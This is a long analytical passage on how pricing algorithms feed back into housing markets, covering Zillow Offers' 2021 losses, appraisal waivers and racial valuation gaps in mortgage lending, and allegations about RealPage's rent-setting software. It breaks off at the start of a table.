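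Zillow reported that revenue from Zillow Offers rose from $1.71 billion in 2020 to $5.98 billion in 2021. But in the third quarter of 2021, the company bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

On October 17, Bloomberg reported that Zillow would make no new offers for the rest of the year. Zillow confirmed this the next day and blamed a backlog of renovations. Two weeks later, analysts at KeyBanc found that it had listed many of its homes for less than it had paid. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), Bloomberg reported on November 1 that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, and Zillow announced the closure a day later. It also said it would cut a quarter of its workforce, which is between 1,600 and 2,000 people, based on a total of over 6,400 reported by Michigan Public and roughly 8,000 reported by The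 Philadelphia Inquirer.

The table combines Michigan Public's counts with figures from Zillow's closure announcement (2021) and its shareholder letter from the following February (2022).

| Zillow Offers in 2021 | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Homes bought | 9,680 | about 8,000 |
| Homes sold | 3,032 | 8,353 |
| Homes held at the end | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Revenue | $1.17 billion | $3.34 billion |
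| Write-down of unsold homes | $304 million | $93 million |
| Loss before tax (Homes segment) | $422 million | $342 million |

The figure of 8,000 is inferred from the number of homes sold in the fourth quarter and the nearly unchanged inventory. Zillow was completing purchases it had agreed to before the closure. For the full year, the Homes segment, which was almost entirely Zillow Offers, lost $881 million before tax. Profits elsewhere in the company reduced its net loss to $528 million.

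Press reports give three figures for the third-quarter loss: $304 million, which is only the write-down; over $380 million, which leaves out interest, depreciation and stock-based pay; and over $420 million, which is the full loss before tax.

### Today's value and the price months later

A Zestimate values a home as of today, but Zillow Offers had to forecast what the home would sell for in three to six months, after Zillow had bought it, repaired it and found a buyer. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said on the November earnings call that the plan required the average return on a home to stay within two percentage points of break-even (Zillow, 2021). Instead, Zillow made 5.76% in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. The actual fourth-quarter loss was 6.19%, or $24,738 per home before interest.

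A resale forecast combines an estimate of the home's current value with a forecast of how fast local prices will grow. Suppose a firm correctly values a home at $400,000, prices have been rising by 1.5% a month, and the firm expects this to continue for the five months until it resells. It forecasts a resale price of about $430,900. If growth slows to 0.5% a month, the home sells for about $410,100, almost 5% less than forecast, even though prices kept rising.

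Allen Parker, Zillow's chief financial officer, said that the company's forecasts had not kept up with the rapid price growth in the first half of 2021. In the second half, prices kept rising, but much more slowly, and the forecasts were too high. When an analyst asked how much of the trouble came from the forecasts and how much from a swing in actual prices, Parker blamed the forecasts.

Zillow's published accuracy figures would not have revealed this problem. Its *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives a median error of 7.26% for off-market homes, but that figure applies to estimates of current value, not forecasts of price growth.

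### Errors that average out and errors that do not

A firm that buys thousands of homes can tolerate large forecast errors on individual homes if the errors are independent. Suppose it buys 5,000 homes that it expects to resell for $400,000 each, and plans to keep 2% ($8,000) per home after all costs. Its forecasts are typically off by 7%, or $28,000. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average error is typically $28,000 ÷ √5,000, or about $400 per home, so the firm makes its planned $40 million, give or take $2 million.

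Now suppose that prices grow more slowly than expected, so every forecast is also 4% too high. The firm gets $16,000 less for each home, and its profit of $40 million becomes a loss of $40 million. In general:

typical error of the average = √(shared error² + individual error² ÷ number of homes)

Buying more homes shrinks only the second term.

| Homes bought | Planned profit | Typical swing from independent errors of 7% | Cost of a shared error of 4% |
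|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.4 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| 5,000 | $40 million | $2 million | $80 million |
| 50,000 | $400 million | $6 million | $800 million |

Barton said that Zillow could fix its operations and, in most markets, its forecasts. He argued for closing Zillow Offers because he thought the business needed to be far larger to make money reliably, and at 10 or 20 times the size, an error like that of 2021 could endanger the whole company.

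The write-down alone doesn't prove that Zillow's errors were shared across homes. Accountants record a loss as soon as a home's expected selling price, less selling costs, falls below what the home cost, but they record a gain only when the home sells. Even a firm whose errors cancelled out would therefore have to write down some homes. The fourth-quarter loss of 6.19% is better evidence because it is an average over 8,353 homes, including those that made money. Independent errors of 7% would typically move that average by less than 0.1%.

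Within one year, Zillow underestimated price growth, overestimated it and then underestimated resale prices again. In November, it expected to write off another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it was still committed to buying. It wrote off $93 million, and attributed the smaller figure to higher resale prices than it had expected. The difference is roughly $20,000 for each of about 8,000 homes, or 5% of a $400,000 home.

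### What shareholders alleged and what the courts decided

Shareholders sued two weeks after the closure, arguing that executives had misled them about the business. Zillow's stock had fallen 32% in two days. Much of what outsiders know about how Zillow set its offers comes from this lawsuit, and some of it is only alleged.

According to the complaint, as summarised in the court order in Zillow's petition, Zillow had fallen behind rival iBuyers by early 2021. It had told investors that it aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month, and it started an internal programme called Project Ketchup to speed up purchases. Managers then allegedly added "overlays" that raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. Zillow attributed the increase, when speaking to investors, to strong demand and better pricing models, including a new neural-network version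 of the Zestimate. The programme also allegedly cut contractors' pay and the range of repairs they did, so many contractors took on less work and unsold homes piled up.

The case never reached a trial. In *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed the claims about one set of statements and let the rest go ahead. In August 2024, the court allowed the shareholders to sue as a class. It then put the case on hold while Zillow appealed, according to *Case Update* (2024) by Hagens Berman, the shareholders' law firm. An appeals court upheld the class ruling in September 2025. On October 5, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to its docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026).

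Zillow agreed to settle about three weeks later. *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the company did not admit wrongdoing, that insurance would cover about $48 million and that a judge still had to approve the deal. Hagens Berman (2026) said it would ask the court for preliminary approval, after which shareholders can object or opt out.

The appeals court decided only that the shareholders could sue together. It found that Zillow's autumn disclosures matched its earlier statements about progress on its pricing models closely enough to allow a joint suit. It did not decide whether the earlier statements were fraudulent.

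Zillow has, however, in effect acknowledged that staff used manual overlays. The company told the appeals court that it had not revealed its use of them until November 9 and 17, 2021, after the period covered by the lawsuit. How many offers the overlays raised, and by how much on average, remains unproven, and a settlement would end the case without a trial on those questions.

### Why Zillow overpaid

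The slowdown in price growth explains why the errors were shared and why returns swung by 12 percentage points in two quarters. It was drift in the sense used earlier, because growth could have slowed whether or not Zillow was buying. But Opendoor went through the same slowdown and stayed in business, so the market alone probably does not explain why Zillow Offers closed. The comparison is imperfect, because Zillow had a profitable advertising business to fall back on and Opendoor did not.

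Zillow's decision to grow made the error much more expensive. Parker confirmed on the call that the company had chosen to expand after a good first quarter. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter, or about 3,200 a month, well short of the alleged target of 5,000. A purchase target can also cause overpayment directly, because staff who have to meet it will raise offers that owners refuse as too low.

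The overlays could have been large enough to explain the whole loss. A 7% overlay on a $400,000 home is $28,000, slightly more than Zillow lost on the average home it sold in the fourth quarter. But 7% is the alleged maximum, and the average is unknown. The overlays may have been reasonable when Zillow introduced them. If the model lagged a fast-rising market, as Parker said, adding a few percent in the spring would have brought offers closer to the true price. The same overlay would have been a mistake in the autumn, when growth had slowed. An outsider who sees only the final offer can't tell whether the model was wrong, the staff were wrong, or both.

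About 90% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer did not sell to it, so there was ample scope for adverse selection. In Vanek Smith and Ma's *iBuyers use data to buy houses and turn a profit*, the economist Gregor Matvos, a co-author of the earlier study of iBuyers by Buchak and colleagues, describes adverse selection as a basic weakness of the business. However, owners' private knowledge of problems such as noisy neighbours and damp basements did not improve between June and December, so ordinary adverse selection, which can lower returns in every quarter, is a poor explanation for a sudden swing.

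A different form of adverse selection fits the timing better. Owners can notice a change in the market before the model's estimates reflect it. While prices are accelerating, they refuse offers that have become too low, and when growth slows, they accept offers that have become too high. Suppose a firm's offers are 4% too low in one quarter, when it buys 2,000 homes, and 4% too high in the next, when it buys 10,000. The errors average zero across the two quarters, but the firm overpays by an average of 2.7% per home. A firm using a lagging model can therefore lose money even if the model's overestimates and underestimates are equally large.

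The shortage of repair workers explains the October pause better than it explains the loss. Third-quarter revenue from the Homes segment was $1.19 billion, while Zillow had forecast about $1.45 billion. Parker cited an industry-wide shortage of workers and said the company had also overestimated how quickly it could scale up. But the segment's interest expense for the quarter was $15.7 million, about a twentieth of the write-down. Delays hurt Zillow mainly by exposing it to price changes for longer, and they would have done much less harm if prices had kept rising as fast as Zillow expected.

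These explanations work together. The slowdown made the forecasts too high, Zillow applied them to thousands of homes in its push for growth, and the backlog made it harder to sell those homes before the error grew. The overlays are the largest unknown because they could account for anywhere from almost none to most of the overpayment.

### How much of the loss was feedback

Zillow's purchases could have raised its later offers in a few ways. If it paid too much for a home, the recorded sale could raise the Zestimates of similar homes nearby, and so Zillow's offers for them. Zillow reported that it rebuilt the Zestimate in 2021 to react faster to market trends, and a faster model would also reflect the company's own purchase prices sooner. Buyers whom Zillow outbid might also have offered more for the next home.

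Fortune (2022) wrote that Zillow "likely helped to bid up prices" in a very hot market, often competing with first-time buyers, but was unlikely to have moved the national market alone. Fortune did not measure the effect. Zillow replied that it had resold homes quickly and that most of those it bought were not yet for sale. Matvos also doubted that iBuyers had inflated prices, because they made only about 1% of recent purchases. Neither side compared prices near Zillow's purchases with prices elsewhere.

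Zillow's losses are evidence against a strong feedback loop. If ordinary buyers had taken Zillow's prices as a guide to what homes were worth, Zillow could have resold its homes at those prices. Fortune describes a home that Zillow bought for $350,000 and almost immediately relisted for $366,000, but which sold for $329,000 after three months.

A weaker loop could still have added to the overpayment. To get a rough idea of how much, let e be the original overpayment, caused by the growth forecasts and overlays, and let z be the additional error from feedback. Zillow's purchases are a share s of the comparable sales, and each carries the whole error, e + z. The other sales carry only α × z, because ordinary buyers see the Zestimate but not Zillow's growth forecasts. Malik and Manzoor found that Zestimates rise by about 0.75% when the comparable sales rise by 1%. If the loop has time to settle:

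z = 0.75 × [s × (e + z) + (1 − s) × α × z]

The table shows feedback's share of the total overpayment, z ÷ (e + z), for the low and high values of α from the studies of published Zestimates.

| Zillow's share of comparable sales | Feedback's share if α = 0.15 | Feedback's share if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 4% | 9% |
| 20% | 16% | 29% |

Zillow's share of the national market was below the share in the table's first row. About 6.1 million existing homes sold in 2021, so the 9,680 homes Zillow bought in the third quarter were roughly 0.6% of an average quarter's sales. Its share was higher in the cities where it was active. In a city where Zillow made 5% of purchases, feedback would account for about $1,000 of a $25,000 overpayment at the lower level of reliance on the Zestimate and about $2,200 at the higher level. Feedback would be a major cause of overpayment only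 in neighbourhoods where Zillow bought a large share of the homes and people relied heavily on the Zestimate.

The calculation probably overstates this part of the loop. Zillow bought homes at its highest pace for only a few months, which left little time for its purchases to enter the records, change the Zestimates and lead to new offers. It also resold the homes, and the lower resale prices became comparable sales too. But the calculation leaves out any effect on the buyers Zillow outbid, and on owners who used its offer as a minimum when negotiating with other buyers. Those effects could be larger, and nobody has measured them for Zillow.

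If Zillow's demand had been holding prices up, prices should have weakened after it stopped making offers in October. Yet fourth-quarter resale prices were higher than the company had forecast in November. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because the forecast may have been too pessimistic and Zillow was still completing thousands of purchases it had already agreed to.

### Records that would settle the question

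A researcher could answer part of the question with public records. Deeds name the buyer, so the researcher could locate Zillow's purchases and follow the prices of similar homes nearby. But Zillow chose where to buy, and it may have chosen neighbourhoods where prices were about to rise anyway. The October pause helps separate the two explanations, because Zillow stopped making offers everywhere at once. If its purchases had been raising prices, price growth should have slowed more after the pause in neighbourhoods where it had bought many homes than in similar ones in the same city where it had bought few. The researcher would also have to account for the homes Zillow was then putting back on the market, which would lower prices in the same places.

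Testing whether the purchases raised Zillow's later estimates would require the Zestimates that the website displayed at the time, because the charts on Zillow's pages show recalculated values. Zillow could run a more direct test by retraining its 2021 models without the homes it bought and resold, then recalculating its offers. The change in the offers would measure how much its own transactions influenced them through the training data. If Zillow already excluded those homes from its training data and comparable sales, this part of the feedback loop never existed.

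Separating the other causes requires a record of every offer, including those that owners refused. For each home, the record would list the model's estimate of current value, its growth forecast, any overlay, the final offer and the home's next sale price, whoever sold it. The overlays could be read directly from the record. Comparing the growth forecasts with local price indexes would show the cost of the slowdown, and comparing the homes Zillow bought with those whose owners refused would show the cost of adverse selection.

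## Valuation models in mortgage lending

A mortgage lender needs to know what a home would sell for if the borrower stopped paying. In the largest US programmes, a model can approve the agreed price without an appraisal. Otherwise, the lender orders an appraisal from a person. The model can therefore allow a high price to stand, but it can't lower a price by itself.

Critics argue that valuation models perpetuate past undervaluation of homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods. Several studies have found larger percentage errors there, but larger errors do not by themselves show that valuations are systematically too low. The studies also did not examine whether the errors affected lending decisions and, through them, later sale prices.

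### How a low valuation changes a sale

Lenders limit each loan by its *loan-to-value ratio* (LTV), the loan divided by the home's value. For a purchase, they use the lower of the agreed price and the valuation. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $400,000 with 10% down, borrowing $360,000 at an LTV of 90%. If an appraiser then values the home at $380,000, a lender with a 90% limit will lend only $342,000, and the buyer needs $58,000 in cash instead of $40,000. A buyer without the money can ask the seller for a lower price or withdraw from the purchase. A lender with a looser limit could still lend $360,000, but the LTV would be almost 95%, which usually makes the loan more expensive. Brown and Engler (2023), in *Governing the Ascendancy of Automated Valuation Models*, describe the same consequences when a model undervalues a home and no appraisal follows.

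A valuation that is too low can reduce the sale price, but one that is too high hardly affects it. If the appraiser values the home at $420,000, the lender still bases the loan on the agreed price of $400,000, and the seller has no reason to reopen the deal. The valuation therefore acts as a soft ceiling on the price, whereas the Florida researchers' theory treats Zillow's estimates as a floor. A single reliance figure, α, describes this uneven response poorly.

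### Approving a price without an appraisal

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under government control, buy mortgages from lenders. Lenders want to be able to sell loans to them, so the two companies' rules largely determine when a home needs an appraisal. Both offer appraisal waivers.

Fannie Mae's *Value Acceptance* (2025) describes how a lender can get an appraisal waived. The lender enters a purchase in Fannie Mae's underwriting software, with the contract price as the home's value. The software uses a database of millions of past appraisals and proprietary analytics to determine how much checking the home needs. If it offers a waiver and the lender takes it, Fannie Mae accepts the contract price as the value and gives up most of its right to hold the lender responsible if that value is wrong. The lender must still order an appraisal if it has reason to think one is warranted,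 but it has less to lose from an inflated price. Freddie Mac's *Automated Collateral Evaluation (ACE)* describes its own version, which also uses proprietary models, historical data and public records.

Until 2025, a purchase qualified for a waiver only if the loan-to-value ratio (LTV) was 80% or less. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, then raised the limit to 90%, and to 97% if a trained person inspects the home and collects data. Fannie Mae made the change in January 2025 and Freddie Mac in March. Fannie Mae still excludes homes priced at $1 million or more, manufactured homes and buildings with two to four units. In June 2026, it also ended a separate waiver programme for high-needs rural areas, according to Newrez's *Announcement 2026-046 Conventional/Conforming Agency Guideline Update* (2026).

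Higher loan-to-value (LTV) limits leave less room for pricing errors. At an LTV of 80%, a buyer can overpay by 25% before the loan exceeds what the home is worth. At 90% the margin is 11%, and at 97% it is 3%.

The table shows how many loans had waivers, using data from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. The 2026 figures come from *Putting Fannie Mae’s $3 Billion Appraisal Savings Estimate in Context* (2026), and the 2025 figures come from *Purchase Appraisal Waivers* (2025). Both are from the Appraisal Institute, which represents appraisers, who lose work to waivers.

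| Share of loans with a waiver | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| All loans, March 2026 | 25% | 32% |
| Refinances with no cash taken out, March 2026 | 48% | 52% |
| Purchases, September 2025 | 11.9% | 16.5% |

The combined share was 28% in March 2026, down from a peak of nearly 50% during the refinancing boom of 2021. Waivers are most common for refinances, where they affect the feedback loop least because a refinance produces no sale price. Home equity loans, for which lenders often use a model's valuation without an appraiser, also produce no sale price.

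Waivers for purchases with small down payments are growing, however. Among Fannie Mae purchase loans with LTVs between 80% and 90%, the share with a waiver rose from about 2% to 9% in the year to March 2026. Appraisers had opposed the higher limits. According to Valuation Review, they complained that about 40% of purchase loans with LTVs of 76% to 80% already had waivers in July 2024. This cluster just under the old limit may partly reflect some buyers adjusting their down payments to qualify.

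### Appraisers who know the price

Appraisers usually know the contract price before they value a home. Brown and Engler cite several analyses in which about 30% of appraisals matched the contract price exactly. In rural areas, 90% matched or exceeded it. If appraisers judged homes independently of the contract price and erred equally in both directions, about half of their valuations would match or exceed it.

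The feedback loop existed before models began to replace appraisers. Appraisers were already confirming agreed prices, and other appraisers were using the resulting sales to support later valuations. A model without access to the contract price could be a more independent check. But an unbiased model would value about half of correctly priced homes below their price, so a waiver programme has to allow some margin.

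The table shows the effect different margins would have if a model's errors followed a bell curve and 95% of its estimates were within 10% of the home's value. The ratings agency Fitch found roughly this accuracy in seven providers' models, according to Brown and Engler.

| How far the model's value may fall below the price | Correctly priced homes it approves | Homes priced 10% too high that it approves |
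|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 3% |
| 5% | 84% | 19% |
| 10% | 97% | 58% |

With a 5% margin, the model does not approve 81% of the overpriced homes, but the lender then sends those to appraisers. If appraisers would confirm 90% of such prices, the waiver programme raises the share that gets through from 90% to 92%. If they would confirm only 60%, it raises the share from 60% to 68%. Waivers therefore weaken the limit that appraisals place on prices, and the effect is larger where appraisers are stricter.

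A model's estimate may also depend on the price it is meant to check. Brown and Engler include listing data among the inputs to valuation models, and much of the accuracy of Zillow's model for homes on the market comes from the list price. If a lending model uses the list price, an owner who asks too much also raises the estimate the lender uses to check the price. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's models are proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how far this applies to waivers.

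### Sales that leave no record

When a model's valuation supports the agreed price and the loan closes, the county records the sale, and engineers can use it to train later models. If a low valuation causes the sale to fall through, there is no sale price to record.

Suppose buyers agree to pay $280,000, $290,000, $300,000, $310,000 and $320,000 for five similar homes, and a lender values each home at $300,000, the average of those prices. The seller of the fourth home lowers the price to $300,000, and the sale of the fifth falls through. The four recorded prices average $292,500, so a model trained on them will value the next home 2.5% too low, even though the original valuation was right on average.

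The missing sale also makes the valuations look more accurate. They differed from the five agreed prices by $12,000 on average, but they differ from the four recorded prices by $7,500 on average. One of the two largest misses is not in the recorded prices, and a smaller one has become an exact match.

This example works only if the valuation is final. In the waiver programmes, if the model doesn't approve the $320,000 price, an appraiser values the home, and the sale collapses only if that valuation is also too low. Most of the missing sales should therefore result from human appraisals, although a model trained on the remaining sales still lacks data on the ones that collapsed.

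Fannie Mae probably has much of the information that public records lack. Its software receives the contract price before a loan closes. It also doesn't offer an appraisal waiver if any lender has uploaded an appraisal of the home in the past 120 days, which prevents a buyer with a low appraisal from getting a waiver elsewhere. Fannie Mae could estimate how often sales fail after a low valuation by matching submitted prices and appraisals with later deeds. It would have to allow for buyers who changed their minds or found another lender.

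Waivers leave a different gap in the data. The sale price is recorded, but no appraiser describes the home's condition. According to Independent Banker's *FHFA updates enable faster, fairer mortgages*, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac rely on their shared appraisal dataset when they waive an appraisal on a purchase. So each waiver draws on past appraisals without adding a new one. FHFA is partly offsetting this by adding to the dataset appraisals from applications for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

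The remaining appraisals are becoming more detailed. Since November 2, 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have required a new data format, the Uniform Appraisal Dataset 3.6, though some lenders may use the old one until May 19, 2027. McKissock's *UAD 3.6 Implementation Timeline and Policy Changes (Updated 2026)* (2026) lists fields for features that appraisers often described only in comments, such as updates to kitchens and bathrooms. Appraisers now also rate a home's interior and exterior separately. A model could use these fields to tell a renovated home from a neglected one on the same street. But the data will come disproportionately from homes that did not qualify for a waiver, and those homes may differ from the ones whose prices the model accepts.

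### What loan defaults show

Brown and Engler cite a comparison in which loans that went through Freddie Mac's model were 9.6% less likely to default than similar loans with an appraisal. If 2% of the loans with appraisals defaulted, about 1.8% of those with waivers would default. If models approved many inflated prices, loans with waivers might instead default more often.

This is reassuring about the loans Freddie Mac chose for waivers, but it doesn't show that skipping the appraisal made them safer. Freddie Mac offers waivers where it considers the home and the loan low-risk, and a comparison of similar loans can adjust only for the risks recorded in its data.

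Other evidence suggests that models detect some overpricing that appraisers miss. Brown and Engler report that mortgages default more often when the appraisal exactly matches the contract price, and also when it is far above the estimate of a model from CoreLogic, which sells such models.

However, defaults are a poor test for a feedback loop. A borrower in trouble can usually sell the home and repay the loan if prices have risen, so inflated prices cause few defaults while they stay inflated. Defaults therefore would not reveal a loop that kept prices too high, much as heavy reliance on a Zestimate hides its true error.

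Research on waivers has paid less attention to sale prices. Bosshardt, Doerner and Xu, economists at FHFA, studied why lenders use waivers and how waivers affect the speed of early repayment. They found that waivers became more common after Freddie Mac aligned its eligibility rules with Fannie Mae's around the start of the pandemic. Researchers could also use rule changes like this to look for an effect on prices. If waivers loosen the ceiling, fewer sales with LTVs between 80% and 90% should have ended in a price cut or a cancellation after early 2025, compared with sales whose eligibility did not change.

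### Larger errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods

The best-known evidence on race and valuation models comes from the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington. In a paper from December 2020 and an article the following March, its researchers compared a model's estimates with actual sale prices in Atlanta, Memphis and Washington, DC. DS News reports that dollar errors were larger in majority-white neighbourhoods, but errors as a percentage of sale price were larger in majority-Black ones. Brown and Engler report that the percentage errors were about twice as large in majority-Black neighbourhoods. *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Neal, Zhu and Young, 2021) attributes the difference to consistently lower sale prices there.

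In one example, a model values one home at $100,000 and another at $400,000, and each sells for $15,000 more. The error is 15% of the first estimate and about 4% of the second.

This is partly arithmetic, but it matters to borrowers because lenders set their limits as percentages. Suppose both buyers plan to put 10% down, and the lender will lend only 90% of the model's estimate. The buyer of the $115,000 home needs $25,000 in cash instead of $11,500, more than twice as much. The buyer of the $415,000 home needs $55,000 instead of $41,500, about a third more.

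The early studies lacked data on the homes' condition, which could have explained the gap. *Revisiting Automated Valuation Model Disparities in Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Zhu, Neal and Young, 2022) returned to the subject. An Urban Institute analysis of Atlanta and Memphis accounted for condition and still found error rates as much as five percentage points higher in majority-Black areas (National Mortgage News, *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*).

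The same article reports a contrary result from Veros, which sells valuation models. Veros tested its own model in 50 Chicago zip codes and found no significant link between racial composition and the size of the errors. Both results can be true, since they concern different models and cities. A zip code can also contain quite different neighbourhoods, which makes a local disparity harder to detect.

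Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction*, trained six kinds of model on data about 232,057 homes in San Antonio to predict how much each home's value would change in a year. The actual changes had little relation to a neighbourhood's racial and ethnic make-up. The predictions were more closely related to it, to a degree that varied by model, even though none of the models used race or ethnicity as an input. One model relied heavily on unemployment and the share of homes that are rented, both of which are correlated with race.

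So a model can introduce a disparity that barely exists in its training data. But the study used tax assessors' valuations, not sale prices, as the "actual" values, so it can't show whether the models undervalue homes relative to the market. It also included only 5,893 homes in majority-Black areas.

### Whether the valuations are too low

A model can make large percentage errors in a neighbourhood without valuing its homes too low on average. Brown and Engler report that models' errors in Black neighbourhoods are fairly evenly split between overestimates and underestimates, while human appraisers mostly underestimate. The Urban Institute's results on the size of errors are therefore not evidence of systematic undervaluation.

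AEI compared appraisals with automated values and found small differences between Black and white borrowers. National Mortgage News' *Automated valuation models may eliminate racial bias in appraisals* reports a gap of 0.7% for refinances and 0.8% for purchases when the model left out race and location, and of 2.3% and 2.4% when it included them. But this comparison can't reveal errors that appraisers and the model share, because the two values would match even if both were 10% too low.

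Sale prices are a better benchmark, but they may also reflect discrimination. Using 2018 sales in Atlanta, *To Err Is Automated* found that prices in majority-Black neighbourhoods were 64.2% lower than in majority-white ones, other things equal. They were 49.3% lower in redlined neighbourhoods, which federal maps had once marked as risky for lending.

Researchers disagree about how much of such a gap is undervaluation. Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* defends an estimate of 23% against critics at AEI. The critics reduced it to 16% by comparing neighbourhoods with similar incomes, and to 9% by also changing the other controls. Brookings objects that the income comparison leaves out the poorest and richest neighbourhoods.

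Tech Policy Press' *AI in Property Valuation* points out that a model that predicted all these prices perfectly would reproduce any discrimination they contain. Its true error, in the sense used for the Zestimate, would be zero, because the homes would have sold for the same prices without it. The low valuations it gave lenders and owners would result from buyers' behaviour or past policy rather than from the model. To show that the model keeps prices down, a researcher would need evidence that they would otherwise have risen.

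### Whether low valuations lower later prices

The Urban Institute's 2020 paper did suggest how this could happen. According to the MReport's summary, the paper argued that comparable sales may carry past bias into new valuations, and that a low valuation could cancel a sale. The researchers presented these as risks and called for more research.

In theory, the loop can start even with a model whose errors are equally often too high and too low, because those errors can push prices down if lenders act only on the low ones. Suppose buyers and sellers always agree on a price equal to the home's true value, every lender treats the model's estimate as a limit, and every seller accepts the estimate when it is lower. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average sale price falls short of the true value by about 0.4 times the errors' standard deviation. Retraining the model on those prices lowers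 its estimates, so the limit applies to more sales.

| Average shortfall in sale prices | Errors with a standard deviation of 5% | Errors with a standard deviation of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 round | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| After 2 rounds | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| After 5 rounds | 5.1% | 10.1% |

In a market where doubling the valuation error doubles the shortfall, the larger errors that the Urban Institute found in majority-Black neighbourhoods would alone be enough to make prices fall further there.

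The US market differs from this calculation at the key step. When a model's valuation doesn't support the agreed price, the lender usually orders an appraisal, instead of the buyer having to renegotiate with the seller. Some buyers also pay cash, and some sellers refuse to lower the price. The calculation applies better to a future in which lenders treat models' valuations as final and don't turn to an appraiser.

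For now, human appraisers are the more likely source of a downward loop. In a working paper for FHFA, Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues (2024) found that appraisals below the contract price were at least 23% more likely in majority African American neighbourhoods than in those with no African American residents. They controlled for many details of the appraisal, including the appraiser. A second method, which used neighbourhoods' historical racial make-up, gave an increase of at least 13%. These increases are relative, so a 23% increase would raise a rate of 8% to just under 10%. The study did not examine what happened to prices afterwards.

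The disparity faded where the appraiser had worked in the neighbourhood before, or where other appraisers had recently valued many homes there, which suggests that a lack of local information causes much of the disparity. Waivers could therefore help or hurt. When a model approves a price, no appraiser can undervalue the home. But a model with larger percentage errors in a neighbourhood will probably approve fewer sales there, and each approval leaves appraisers with one fewer recent valuation to learn from.

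## RealPage and rents set on a model's recommendation

Rent-setting software recommends the rent, whereas a mortgage valuation can only leave an agreed price unchanged or call it into question. A landlord can let the software's recommendation take effect without looking at it. RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest US seller of such software for apartment buildings.

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that competing landlords used its software to share private data and keep rents high. The two main estimates of the harm range from $25 to $70 a month for each apartment priced with the software. Both measure coordination between landlords, without isolating the effect of a model learning from rents it has set.

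### From private leases to a recommended rent

Much of what outsiders know about the software comes from the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), an amended complaint that quotes company documents and testimony. RealPage settled before trial, so no court has tested these allegations against it.

RealPage's main products, AI Revenue Management and its predecessor YieldStar, covered about 3 million apartments. Every night they collected landlords' private records, including the length of each signed lease, its rent after discounts, and how many people had visited or applied. Other RealPage products supplied similar records, for over 16 million apartments in all. Asking rents are public, but landlords don't advertise what existing tenants pay when they renew.

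According to the Justice Department, AI Revenue Management used these records in three stages:

1. **Training.** Three or four times a year, RealPage retrained its models of supply and demand on millions of signed leases, along with applications and renewals.
2. **Recommending a rent for each floor plan.** Every night, the software forecast vacancies and applications for each group of similar apartments. It estimated how many leases the landlord would gain or lose at each rent, partly from rivals' records, and recommended a change if leasing was off target or rivals' rents had moved.
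3. **Pricing each apartment.** Once the manager had entered a rent for the floor plan, the software adjusted it for the view, the time the apartment had stood empty and the number of leases due to end at the same time.

Built-in rules then raised many of the recommended rents. The software could recommend a rent above the range it calculated from competitors' leases, but never one below it. If it predicted too few tenants to meet the landlord's target, it lowered the target instead of the rent. When a floor plan reached its target occupancy, the software recommended the highest rent that competitors charged.

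Another rule, the "governor", treated rises and falls differently. If the recent average rent is $2,000 and the software calculates that $2,040 would be best, it recommends $2,040, but if it calculates $1,960, it recommends staying at $2,000. A $40 error upward and a $40 error downward therefore raise the average recommendation by $20. The Florida researchers had to assume that sellers treat a Zestimate as a floor, whereas RealPage allegedly programmed a similar asymmetry into its product.

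### What acceptance rates leave out

Each morning, a property manager could accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter another figure. She could accept many recommendations at once, but had to justify each refusal in writing. If a RealPage adviser disagreed, the dispute went to her regional manager. Landlords could also turn on "auto-accept", which by default approved changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week.

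Newsday notes that landlords do not have to follow the recommendations. By RealPage's measure, they accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. The Justice Department replies that nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation and over 85% were within 5%.

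Neither set of figures measures reliance (α). If the rent is $2,000 and the software recommends $2,040, a manager who ignores the recommendation and keeps the rent at $2,000 is still within 2.5% of it. So the wider bands can make reliance look stronger than it is.

The acceptance rate can also understate reliance. Suppose the software recommends $2,030, $2,060, $2,090 and $2,120 on four successive days. A manager who keeps the old rent on the first and third days and accepts the recommendation on the second and fourth has an acceptance rate of 50%, but her rent still ends at the recommended $2,120. To measure reliance, a researcher would need to know how rents moved after recommendations changed for reasons unrelated to the building. Fu and colleagues used Zillow's algorithm updates as changes of this kind.

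After a tenant signed a lease, the rent entered the nightly data that shaped RealPage's recommendations for that building and its competitors, and later the training data. RealPage also recorded vacancies and applications, so its data included apartments that were priced too high to rent, whereas a home sale that falls through produces no sale price. Those vacancies should have pushed recommendations down, but the rule that lowered the leasing target weakened this correction.

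### Learning from its own rents, and pricing alike

A model that learns from rents it has set creates a feedback loop. Competing landlords who use a shared tool to price alike are coordinating, and either the loop or the coordination can occur without the other.

Take two similar apartment buildings on the same street. Each loses one lease for every $10 it adds to its rent and gains one for every $50 its neighbour adds. For simplicity, we assume the landlords care only about revenue.

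| Monthly rents | Leases in the first building | Its monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
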